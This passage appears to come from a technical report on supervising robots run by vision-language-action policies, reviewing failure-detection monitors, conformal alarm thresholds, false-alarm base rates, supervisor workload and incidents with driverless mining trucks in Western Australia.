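Most VLAs plan several movements at once, carry out the first few, and then plan again from new camera images. If the policy plans ten movements and the arm carries out five, the remaining five cover the same moments as the first five of the next plan. These overlapping plans nearly match when the work is going well and often diverge when it is going badly.

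Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, turn this into a score:

disagreement = average over *i* and *d* of |old(R+*i*, *d*) − new(*i*, *d*)| / v(*d*)

- R is the number of movements the arm carried out before planning again.
- old(R+*i*, *d*) is the gripper position in direction *d* that the old plan gave for a certain moment.
- new(*i*, *d*) is the position that the new plan gives for the same moment.
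- v(*d*) is how far the gripper moves in that direction during the overlapping part of the new plan.

Dividing by v(*d*) makes the score stricter during slow, precise work, because a disagreement of two centimetres matters more while the arm eases a casting out of the mould than while it swings towards the tank. A single change of plan is often a sensible correction, so the researchers also smooth the score by giving each new value a weight of only 10%, which delays the alarm.

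The score takes almost no extra computation, since the policy has already produced both plans. It can miss smooth failures, in which successive plans agree on the same wrong movement. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) found that simulated robots repeated the same useless grasp with very similar plans each time. The method also has nothing to compare when a policy plans only one movement at a time, as the VLA called OpenVLA does.

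Seligmann and colleagues therefore add another score, which measures how far the policy's internal activations are from those it produced on its training data. Their monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. They tested it on six real-robot tasks with two VLAs. With one of these, π0.5, plan disagreement scored 0.95 on a task with blocks, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the activation score reached 0.73. On a task with a drawer, the activation score was slightly better, at 0.69 against 0.62. The combination came second on both, at 0.81 and 0.68, but it was the only version that did well on nearly all the tasks. That matters because an integrator rarely knows in advance how a policy will fail.

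Neither score requires recordings of failures. That is a real advantage at a foundry, where collecting failures on purpose would mean dropping hot metal.

### The policy's internal activations

As a VLA processes an image, each layer of the model outputs a long list of numbers, called activations. Gu, Ju and colleagues (*SAFE*, 2025) used a small neural network to turn the final layer's activations into a failure score. They ran VLAs on a range of tasks, labelled each complete run as a success or a failure, and trained the network to give high scores throughout failed runs and low scores throughout successful ones.

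In one set of simulated tasks, the activations from failed runs clustered together even across different tasks. When a robot dropped a pot halfway through a run, its activations moved into this cluster. A monitor trained on some tasks might therefore work on others, in which case the foundry would not have to collect examples of failures for every new casting.

This worked fairly well in simulation. On tasks left out of the monitor's training, the better version of SAFE reached an average ROC-AUC of 78%, against 74% for the best alternative. It added less than a millisecond of computing time. Methods that compare many sampled plans were much slower, because sampling ten plans instead of one made one VLA take about 1.5 times as long to respond and another about 2.2 times as long.

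The results on a real arm were much weaker. Gu and colleagues tested 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and no method exceeded 64% on tasks outside the training set. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. SAFE also needs access to the policy's internals, which a manufacturer may not give to an integrator or employer.

### Predicted future states

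A single image often can't show whether a task is failing. A casting at the bottom of the water tank may be fine while the arm is cooling it, but not once the arm should be lifting it out. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, deal with this by using a world model. Their monitor works in three steps:

1. An image model compresses the last eight camera frames into a list of numbers.
2. The world model combines these numbers with the movements the policy has just planned, and predicts the numbers for the moments ahead.
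3. A third model takes all the predictions since the start of the run and outputs a failure score.

The third model learns which sequences of predictions tend to go with failure by training on runs labelled as successes or failures, so the monitor does more than subtract the prediction from what happened.

Foresight's clearest advantage was on long tasks. On simulated household jobs averaging 8,557 steps, its ROC-AUC was 76%, compared with 72% for the better version of SAFE in that test. On real robots, its ROC-AUC ranged from 79% to 93% across four combinations of robot and policy. Foresight had trained on other runs of the same tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar work, even though they are far higher than SAFE's 64%.

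The monitor's score also depended on which policy produced its training runs. It scored 94% when trained on runs by π0.5 and tested on runs by another policy, ACT, but only 56% when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues think this is because π0.5 sometimes missed a toy, picked up another and came back for the one it had missed, whereas ACT rarely recovered. A monitor trained on ACT could mistake a recovery for a failure. At the foundry, an update that taught the arm to recover better could therefore cause more false alarms until somebody retrained the monitor.

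Foresight needs only the images and planned movements, not the policy's activations, but it requires a lot of computing. Its two large models took about 183 milliseconds per prediction on a data-centre processor.

### RoboMonitor, which uses only the cameras

The most relevant industrial test comes from Siemens. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that receives only the written instruction and images from two or three cameras. It outputs the current phase of the task, such as picking or placing, and the probabilities that the task has failed and that it is complete. Because the monitor uses no data from the robot's controller, an employer could in principle add it to a robot whose manufacturer keeps the AI model secret.

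Labelled failures are scarce and labelling video frame by frame is slow, so the Siemens team began with 25 hours of unlabelled recordings left over from developing robot policies. The recordings covered 12 tasks and two kinds of robot. The team trained the model to predict features of future images from the robot's commands, to work out the commands from the change between two moments, and to fill in hidden parts of an image. None of this required anyone to label failures. The finished monitor doesn't use the commands or robot readings that the model was trained with.

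The team then trained RoboMonitor on runs from four tasks, with each moment labelled for phase, failure and completion. They tried 52 runs and then 100, and tested the results on 66 other runs. The table compares RoboMonitor with Robometer, an existing model that the team trained on the same runs. The failure score is average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the failures.

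| Labelled runs | Measure | RoboMonitor | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Correct phase | 93% | 89% |
| 52 | Failure score | 46% | 59% |
| 100 | Correct phase | 94% | 92% |
| 100 | Failure score | 72% | 68% |

With few labelled runs, RoboMonitor identified the phase of a task very well but detected failures poorly, so a buyer shouldn't treat good phase recognition as evidence of good failure detection. Doubling the number of labelled runs barely changed the phase score but raised the failure score by 26 percentage points, which made the extra labelling well worth the effort.

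Siemens also ran the monitor on a real two-armed robot packing reels. One arm put its gripper into a reel, lifted the reel and passed it to the other arm, which placed it in a tote. A planning program chose the robot's skills one at a time and started a preset recovery when the monitor detected a failure. The 40 trials included 18 failures. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 and completed 35 trials. The five incomplete trials match the three missed failures and the two unsuccessful recoveries. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11 and completed 39 trials.

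Neither set of trials produced a false recovery, which is encouraging, but there were few trials. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 59% to 96%. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7% per trial would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms in 40 trials. The monitor had also trained on reel packing, so the trials don't show how well it would work on a new product.

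Each prediction took 180 to 200 milliseconds on a single workstation processor. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 18 to 20 centimetres in that time. The predictions are fast enough to detect a dropped reel so that the robot can start again, but far too slow to replace the gate switch.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

A raw score of 0.3 means nothing until somebody knows what scores a good run produces. Most of these monitors therefore use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past runs without assuming that their scores follow any particular distribution. Foresight's version works like this:

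1. Collect *n* successful runs that the monitor did not train on, and record the score *s* at every moment *t*.
2. For each moment, calculate the average score, μ(*t*), and a measure of how much scores usually vary, σ(*t*).
3. For each run, find the largest deviation above the average: R = the maximum over *t* of (*s*(*t*) − μ(*t*)) / σ(*t*).
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and find the value *q* that a share 1 − α of the R values do not exceed.
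5. Set the threshold at δ(*t*) = μ(*t*) + *q*σ(*t*), and raise an alarm the first time the score reaches it.

The result is a band that widens and narrows during the run. Suppose the foundry has 99 successful runs and accepts 5% false alarms. It sorts the 99 R values and takes the 95th smallest, which might be 2.4. While the arm waits for the mould to open, good runs have an average score of 0.08 with a variation of 0.02, so the threshold is about 0.13. While the gripper closes, the average is 0.20 and the variation is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.32. A score of 0.25 would raise an alarm during the wait but not during the grip.

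Using the largest deviation in each run matters because the monitor checks the score many times. If a run had 100 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, nearly every good run would trigger one. The conformal band limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

A band that changes with time works best when all runs are about the same length, as they are at the casting machine. Seligmann and colleagues used a constant threshold because some of their tasks varied greatly in length.

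### What the threshold guarantees

A new successful run has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm at any point, provided it resembles the calibration runs. More exactly, the new run and the 99 calibration runs must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 runs would have been equally likely. The new run's R value is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration value only if it is among the five largest of the 100, which happens 5% of the time. For the 5% limit to hold exactly, the averages and variations in step 2 should come from a separate set of successful runs.

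The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the foundry might have collected. With one particular set of 99 runs, the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 successful calibration runs.

This argument doesn't involve failed runs, so a monitor that ignored the robot and assigned scores at random would still meet the guarantee while catching only about 5% of failures. When a vendor promises a "statistically guaranteed" monitor, the buyer should ask whether the guarantee also covers missed failures.

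Calibrating a failure detector on failed runs as well as successful ones makes it possible to limit both false alarms and missed failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests many alarm thresholds against two limits: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught by the time they begin. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration runs show, with 90% confidence, that the threshold meets both. If none passes, the method returns no threshold, which warns the buyer before deployment that the detector may not meet the limits.

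The rates they could certify were modest. In half of their 14 simulated set-ups, they could certify a false-alarm rate of at most 20% while catching at least 35% of failures in time. They could certify nothing when the limit on false alarms was 10%. Each set-up used roughly 100 failed runs for calibration. A line that runs 1,000 cycles a shift and fails in 2% of them produces that many in five shifts, so marking when each failure began is more work than collecting the runs.

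### When conditions change

The guarantee weakens once new runs no longer resemble the old ones. In three of the five sets of tests that Gu and colleagues ran on unfamiliar tasks, SAFE raised more false alarms than the chosen limit. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the same problem in their 14 set-ups. In the table, "caught" means the alarm came no later than the failure itself, and the plain conformal method uses a constant threshold based only on successful runs.

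| Method and false-alarm limit | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: caught | Unfamiliar tasks: false alarms | Unfamiliar tasks: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal, 20% | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| Joint limits, 20% | 10% | 58% | 16% | 37% |
| Plain conformal, 10% | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |

On unfamiliar tasks, the joint method stayed within its 20% limit on average, which the researchers present as an advantage. But the plain method with a 10% limit performed almost identically, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing a stricter threshold. The comparison is rough, though, because the joint figures cover only the set-ups that passed certification.

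Another approach is to vary the conditions in the calibration runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) started with SAFE and reran the policy with added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. They added these runs to the monitor's training data, its calibration data or both, then tested the monitor under stronger changes, including new tasks, different lighting and altered starting positions.

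On a real arm with the VLA π0-FAST, adding the runs to both sets raised the ROC-AUC from 55% to 67%. Adding them only to the calibration data raised it to 66% without retraining. With an older VLA, π0, the ROC-AUC rose from 26% to 38%. The researchers calculated these percentages from only nine threshold settings, so they can fall below 50% and are not comparable with the other ROC-AUC figures in this section.

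The same study also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With π0 on the real arm, SAFECAST raised the F1 score from 41% to 54%, but a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 73%, because most of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 81%, while a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 77%.

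The foundry could apply the idea by recording successful runs with steam on the lens, with a lamp moved and with each kind of casting. Successful runs in unusual conditions tend to score higher, so including them usually raises the threshold, which reduces false alarms but may let more failures through. The calibration will still not cover any change that nobody thought to try.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

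An alarm helps most if it comes before the arm drops the casting. SAFE's training labels don't encourage this, because they mark a failed run as failing from its first second, when the robot may still be working normally. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes normal and failing behaviour harder to tell apart. For FailureSpot, they labelled when each failed run first clearly went wrong.

To reduce labelling, the researchers first trained their monitor on rough warning signs calculated from the planned movements, such as disagreement between plans, near-standstill and unusually large motions. People then labelled only the runs on which the monitor was least certain, about 15% of those available for the training tasks.

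The tests were all in simulation. When Ma and colleagues graded the score moment by moment on unfamiliar tasks, FailureSpot reached a ROC-AUC of 91% with π0, against 77% for the better version of SAFE. With π0-FAST, the figures were 86% and 82%. With OpenVLA, which produces no overlapping plans for the monitor to compare, FailureSpot reached 67% at best and SAFE 68%. At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's alarms came before the true start of the failure on average, but many could still have been late if others came very early.

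Podolinsky and colleagues used a stricter test, in which an alarm counts only if it comes no later than the failure in that run. Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20%. On unfamiliar tasks in a large simulated benchmark, FailureSpot scored between 20% and 26%, one version of SAFE between 30% and 41%, and their own monitor, VLA-TuG, between 39% and 47%. FailureSpot's code was not public, so they rebuilt it from the paper, which may account for some of its poor result.

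VLA-TuG also uses the policy's activations, but it trains only on the part of each failed run up to the failure, because later images show what a dropped object looks like and the monitor needs to learn what happens before the drop. In the benchmark, the other ways of labelling reduced the early-detection score by 24% to 50% on average.

The researchers trained the monitor on seven tasks with a real robot arm and tested it on an eighth. VLA-TuG scored 26% and SAFE 25%, both barely better than random alarms. Moving the labelled start of each failure one second later put SAFE ahead. For now, employers have little reason to count on early warning when a robot starts an unfamiliar job.

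### Naming the type of failure

A robot may only need to try again after a missed grasp, but it may need a person's help if it knocks a casting onto its side. VLA-TuG therefore also outputs a probability for each of ten failure types, including a missed grasp, the wrong object, the wrong destination and no progress. Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rare types before testing, which left about seven in simulation and five on the real robot. The accuracy figures give each type equal weight and cover only failures the monitor had already flagged.

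| Test | Correct type | Random guess | Correct type in top three | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 34% | 14% | 65% | 43% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 26% | 14% | 60% | 43% |
| Simulation, new skills | 20% | 14% | 56% | 43% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 54% | 20% | 88% | 60% |
| Real robot, new task | 22% | 20% | 70% | 60% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 44% in top-three accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, from 39% for a method that always names the three most common types to 56%. The gain over random guessing in the same test is 13 percentage points.

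The three suggestions could help a supervisor decide what to check first on familiar work. On a new task, however, the real robot's monitor identified the correct type of failure hardly more often than chance, so an automatic response based on its answer would usually be wrong. Pausing is safer if the robot can hold its load.

### A thousand cycles, and one real alarm in four

Suppose the foundry arm runs 1,000 cycles a shift and 2% of them fail. Its monitor catches 83% of failures, the rate in Siemens's reel-packing trials, and raises a false alarm in 5% of good cycles, a rate assumed for this example.

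| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle fails | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Cycle succeeds | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | **66** | **934** | **1,000** |

Only 17 of the 66 alarms are real, or about one in four. The monitor's error rates look respectable, but there are 49 times as many good cycles as bad ones, so even a small share of them produces most of the alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

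share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of cycles that fail, TPR is the share of failures caught and FPR is the share of good cycles that raise an alarm. With the foundry's numbers, the formula gives 0.0166 / (0.0166 + 0.049), or 25%.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the task fails. In Siemens's reel-packing trials, where 18 of 40 attempts failed, about 93% of alarms from a monitor with the foundry's error rates would be real. Laboratory tests usually contain many failures, because researchers need them, so alarms look far more trustworthy there than they would be on a production line. The joint method was certified to raise false alarms on at most 20% of successful runs and to catch at least 35% of failures. In simulation, where more than half the runs failed, these limits meant that at least 71% of alarms were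 real. At a 2% failure rate, the guaranteed share falls to about 3%.

Improving the policy increases the share of alarms that are false. If the arm fails in only 0.5% of cycles, the monitor catches about four failures a shift and still raises about 50 false alarms, so one alarm in 13 is real. The foundry is better off overall, but the supervisor has more reason to ignore the monitor.

Setting the threshold to catch more failures also causes more false alarms. The next table shows how this might work when 2% of cycles fail. It assumes that the scores of good and failed cycles follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 83% of failures. Real scores will differ, but the pattern is typical.

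| False-alarm rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| 5% | 17 | 3 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |

Moving from 1% to 5% adds about nine false alarms for each additional failure caught. Moving from 5% to 10% adds about 32, and moving from 10% to 20% adds about 90. Accepting 32 false alarms may be worthwhile if each one stops the arm for ten seconds and a missed fragment can wreck the mould. It certainly isn't if each one sends a technician into the cell, because most of the robot deaths in the US records happened during maintenance.

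The foundry can partly avoid this choice by responding to alarms in two stages. It could set a low threshold for having the arm weigh the casting on a scale, and call the supervisor only if the weight is wrong. A hundred unnecessary weighings a shift would take a few minutes, and the scale doesn't rely on the policy's camera. Weighing can detect a broken casting but not one placed crookedly in the press, because its weight is still correct.

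## Organising human supervision

The foundry's execution monitor raises 66 alarms a shift, and a supervisor has to deal with each one. Most evidence on how well people do such work comes from conventional automation, especially process plants, flight decks and driverless mine trucks. Studies of people supervising several robots are newer and smaller, and few involve learned policies.

### What a supervisor needs to know, and how soon

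Situation awareness is human-factors researchers' term for a person's grasp of what is going on. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drones, divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. For example, when part of a casting sticks in the mould, the supervisor has to notice that the gripper holds 2 kilograms instead of 3, work out that the missing kilogram is still in the mould, and realise that the mould will close on it if the cycle restarts.

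Camera feeds mostly help the supervisor notice a problem. To understand an alarm, the supervisor also needs to know what measurement triggered it, what step the robot had reached, and who is nearby. The supervisor needs to know the robot's mode too, because a robot that is only waiting may restart by itself. It is harder to anticipate what a robot will do when it runs a learned policy, because a display of its planned path covers only the next few movements.

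Suppose the supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice an alarm, 10 to find the right screen and 15 to decide. If the mould closes 20 seconds after the arm withdraws, the decision comes 10 seconds too late. A haul truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour would cover more than 300 metres in those 30 seconds. The machine therefore has to pause by itself until the supervisor decides what happens next.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a similar distinction for process plants. Operators can shut a plant down by hand if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She argued that if engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

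The supervisor can work with only a few commands. At the foundry, these would be holding the arm, sending it to a safe state, calling a technician and allowing a restart. EU law sets a similarly short list for supervisors of autonomous mobile machines.

### The limits of watching

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals as their watch went on. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step a second, and press a key whenever it made a double step, which it did twelve times each half-hour at irregular intervals. Over a two-hour watch, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

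Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This is stronger than Mackworth's figures support, since his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. But the foundry's arm fails only 20 times in an eight-hour shift, once every 24 minutes, while Mackworth's pointer made a double step every two and a half minutes. Someone who only watched the arm would probably do worse than his volunteers, unless the failures were much more obvious than a double step.

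People also check automation less when it seems to work. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment in which 24 volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They had to step in when the system missed one. They caught only about a third of its misses when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, volunteers with no other task caught nearly all of the system's misses.

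These were short laboratory sessions, so the percentages won't carry over to a factory. But the combination that caused trouble, steady automation and other tasks, is common at work. A supervisor whose robots have run well for weeks, and who also answers the phone and writes the shift report, is in much the same position as the volunteers who missed two-thirds of the failures.

Operators are often required to keep a log so that they pay attention. Bainbridge doubted that this works, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also warned that an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A learned policy that recovers well can instead hide faults. If a worn gripper pad makes the arm drop its grip four times and succeed on the fifth, the production count still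 looks normal. The foundry should therefore count retries as well as failures.

### Continuous watching, alarms and scheduled checks

A supervisor who responds to alarms doesn't have to watch screens constantly, but depends on the monitor to detect failures. The foundry's monitor misses three of the 20 failures in a shift. If the monitor itself stops working, it raises no alarms, which looks the same to the supervisor as a shift without failures. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where somebody must notice a rare event quickly.

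Scheduled checks are better at finding persistent faults than occasional failures. If the supervisor watches one full cycle every half-hour, or 16 of the shift's 1,000, the chance of seeing any of the three missed failures is only about 5%. But a knocked camera or a dead monitor affects every cycle, so a half-hourly check has a good chance of finding it within 30 minutes. The check should involve more than a glance. For example, the supervisor could have the arm pick up a deliberately light test piece and confirm that the alarm arrives.

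Some machines stop unless an operator checks on them. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes bulldozers at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales that push earth by themselves while an operator monitors them from a trailer. After 12 passes without intervention, a bulldozer stops until the operator reconnects to it.

The foundry should use alarms to detect single failures and scheduled checks to detect lasting faults. Continuous watching is worthwhile for short periods when failures are likely, such as the first hours after retraining or a change of product. People should do this in turns of half an hour or less.

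### How many robots one person can supervise

Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate the largest number of robots that one person can control with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = AT / IT

AT, the activity time, is how long a robot keeps working for each interaction, including the interaction itself. IT, the interaction time, is how long the person spends on each interaction. At the foundry, an alarm comes every 7.3 minutes on average (480 minutes divided by 66 alarms). If each alarm takes the person two minutes, the fan-out is 3.6.

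That figure assumes that the supervisor takes no breaks and that the robots' alarms never overlap. A more useful estimate starts from the whole shift, in which handling one robot's 66 alarms takes 132 of the 480 minutes, including 98 minutes on false alarms. If the foundry limits alarm handling to 70% of the shift, to leave time for breaks, handovers and scheduled checks, the supervisor has 336 minutes. Dividing by 132 gives 2.5, so one person can supervise two such robots. If each alarm took three minutes instead of two, one person could supervise only one robot.

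Simultaneous alarms lower the number further. The figures in the table apply when alarms come at random and a robot stays paused until the supervisor has dealt with it.

| Robots | Minutes of alarms | Share of shift | Alarms that must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 28% | None |
| 2 | 264 | 55% | 28% |
| 3 | 396 | 83% | About half |

With two robots, an alarm that has to wait will wait about a minute on average. This may not matter if the arm is holding a cooled casting above the tank. But if the supervisor had to respond within 30 seconds, they would be late to about one alarm in five. The foundry would then need one supervisor per robot, though it would be better to make the paused robot safe to leave unattended.

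Real alarms are also likely to come together, because steam or a failed lamp can affect both arms at once. After thinking about the first robot for two minutes, the supervisor also has to work out again what the second is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Cutting false alarms would let a supervisor oversee more robots. If weighing each suspect casting first removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, each robot would send the supervisor about 22 alarms, which would take 44 minutes to handle. The 70% limit would then allow seven robots, but about half the alarms would again have to wait. With four robots, the share of alarms that wait would stay near the 28% found with the original two.

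Estimates for learned policies can appear to let one person supervise many more robots. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which covers a method of teaching robots difficult tasks, a person intervened for only 21 to 45 seconds during practice runs of 17 to 41 minutes. The researchers calculate that ten such robots would occupy between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task. They measured only one robot, and they warn that the averages do not rule out simultaneous alerts or long waits. The calculation also counts only the time spent intervening, so it leaves out false alarms, which take up three-quarters of the foundry supervisor's alarm time.

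Waiting for help can cancel the benefit of having robots. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that shared staff and infrastructure with human transporters. One robot needed about 29 minutes of staff support a day and four needed 96 to 100, on a scale adjusted for hospital size. Every robot fleet tested had more late deliveries than its human comparison team, though the increase was only 0.37 percentage points with two robots under one dispatch method. The researchers attribute the additional late deliveries to queues and the need for human support. A factory could easily miss such an effect if it counts the work its robots do but not the help they need.

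Better controls can reduce supervisors' workload. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people who guided a group of robots with higher-level commands rated their workload at 9.66 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.87 when they steered by remote control. But workload scores don't always show how people divide their attention. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality display for managing several robots with plain remote control. Overall workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 out of 5, but people with plain remote control often attended to one robot at a time, while those with the display tended to send robots to search different areas.

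The collision at Wilpinjong in May 2019 happened partly because a trainee supervising three dozers was attending to only one of them. An experienced operator was beside the trainee. The main screen showed four camera views of the dozer the trainee had selected, with two small views of each of the others at the side. When one dozer stopped pushing, the trainee switched to it to find the fault. Meanwhile another reversed into a manned excavator and kept trying to reach its programmed position for about 14 seconds. The excavator's driver was unhurt but needed help to get out.

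The NSW Resources Regulator also found that the mound of earth separating the machines was missing and that the driver thought all the dozers had moved elsewhere during his break. Three dozers may have been manageable in normal work, but they were too many for a supervisor who was also the last protection against a collision.

### Driverless trucks in Western Australia

Driverless haul trucks have worked commercially in Australia and Chile since 2008. By 2022, Australian mines ran 706 of the world's 1,070, according to a study funded by the US occupational safety research institute NIOSH (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, 2023). At the Roy Hill mine, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). These trucks are conventional automated machines that follow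 lanes people have drawn on a digital map.

A controller in a control room directs the trucks, deals with stoppages and talks to people in the pit by radio and phone. A colleague called a builder plans the digital roads. Companies usually put the control room at the mine first, but are increasingly moving controllers to remote centres, for example in Perth.

Neither a remote controller nor a driverless truck can detect that a road is slippery, so somebody in the pit has to report it before the control room can slow the trucks down. After a wet-weather collision at its Jimblebar mine in 2019, BHP confirmed that it had not applied speed restrictions because the weather changed so suddenly, the trade publication Fully Loaded reported. The regulator issued an improvement notice. A driver would have felt the first skid and might have warned the others by radio.

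Mines surround the area where autonomous trucks work with boundaries and controlled entry points. Vehicles that enter normally carry a site-awareness system, which broadcasts their position and shows the driver the planned paths of nearby trucks. The trucks treat a zone around each of these vehicles as closed. A vehicle without the system needs an escort that has it. These controls still depend on people. At Jimblebar, trucks drove into work areas that light-vehicle drivers had forgotten to lock electronically.

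Underground mines usually keep all people and other equipment out of the zones where automated loaders run. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries involving those loaders and think the separation is part of the reason. But someone has started machines in a closed area while people were at another working face inside it.

The main guidance is a 2015 code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, then the state's mining regulator. It recommends separating driverless machines from manned ones where possible and controlling who enters the driverless area. Workers need a documented competence assessment before they start. Supervisors should check that people are competent, look for hazards, record when machines go outside their approved limits, and refer to management any situation the site rules don't cover.

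Some of the department's reporting rules would suit other industries. A mine must report a machine that starts moving before the all-clear, or one that fails to stop when the control room tells it to, even if nobody gets hurt. Following the code is not compulsory, but courts may use it as evidence of what a mine could reasonably have done. The code's biggest gap is that it does not apply to remote operations centres, where more and more supervision happens. It also sets no limit on the number of trucks per controller.

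Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents with automated equipment in the regulator's public summaries from January 2010 to May 2021, 53 of them involving trucks. In the most common type, which occurred 18 times, a manned vehicle entered a truck's path and the truck braked. Seven of these incidents ended in a collision. In another ten incidents, trucks lost traction on wet roads. The summaries are useful for learning about causes, but they can't be used to calculate risk because they don't include hours worked.

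WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* covers a collision on a night shift in 2014. A controller sent a truck through a turning loop that was in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. A water-cart driver coming the other way didn't know the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart too late to stop from about 40 kilometres per hour, and the driver suffered minor injuries. The cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but drivers can't watch a screen and the road at once. In a separate incident, a near miss, the screen between the front seats distracted the driver.

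In December 2019 two trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed. Vehicles near them had lost contact with the control system, which was keeping a protected zone around those vehicles. Staff believed the trucks themselves had lost contact, and two operators went to drive them away by hand. As the operators were about to board, somebody deactivated the last of the vehicles that had lost contact, which removed the zone. The trucks sounded their horns and drove off. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

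DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the regulator under a later name, lists several contributory causes. People did not understand the trucks' modes, nobody looked at the mode lights, and staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. Earlier communication faults may also have made the operators less alert to danger. The trucks worked as designed, and control room staff knew they had stopped but were wrong about why. A display showing the reason might have prevented the mistake.

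Company figures suggest that automated trucks are much safer overall. At Jimblebar, truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which BHP introduced automation. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at automated sites and 2.76 at manual ones. This tenfold difference is too large to dismiss, but differences between sites may explain part of it, since most of Rio Tinto's automated sites are in Australia. Removing drivers also changes who is there to report a near miss.

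A driverless-truck controller interviewed for Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), reported looking after 25 trucks on average and called the work "relentless". Under the foundry's 70% limit, a controller on a 12-hour shift would have about 20 minutes of attention for each of 25 trucks. At 25 trucks per controller, Roy Hill's fleet would need four controllers at a time, plus someone to relieve them.

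Controllers often have no one to relieve them. Chirgwin, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, found that they commonly worked up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break, even to use the toilet. Employers also made them write reports on matters the fleet software had already recorded. An experienced trainer confirmed that burnout was a serious problem. When controllers leave, those who remain have more work to do.

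Controllers can face a network outage, a sliding truck and a breakdown at the same time, while drivers keep calling on the radio. This is almost the opposite of watching Mackworth's quiet dial, so employers who prepare only for boredom will get the staffing wrong. The extra reports take up time and are the kind of second task that made Parasuraman's volunteers miss failures.

### Training and hands-on skill

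Automation takes away the practice supervisors need for emergencies. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills fade without use, yet people usually take over from the machine when something has already gone wrong and the work needs more skill than normal. She worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The foundry will have the same problem when the last worker who unloaded castings by hand retires.

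Western Australian records describe a 2018 incident in which a worker manually drove an automated truck a short distance and parked it, and it then rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that lost driving skill may have contributed, but the summary is too short to confirm this.

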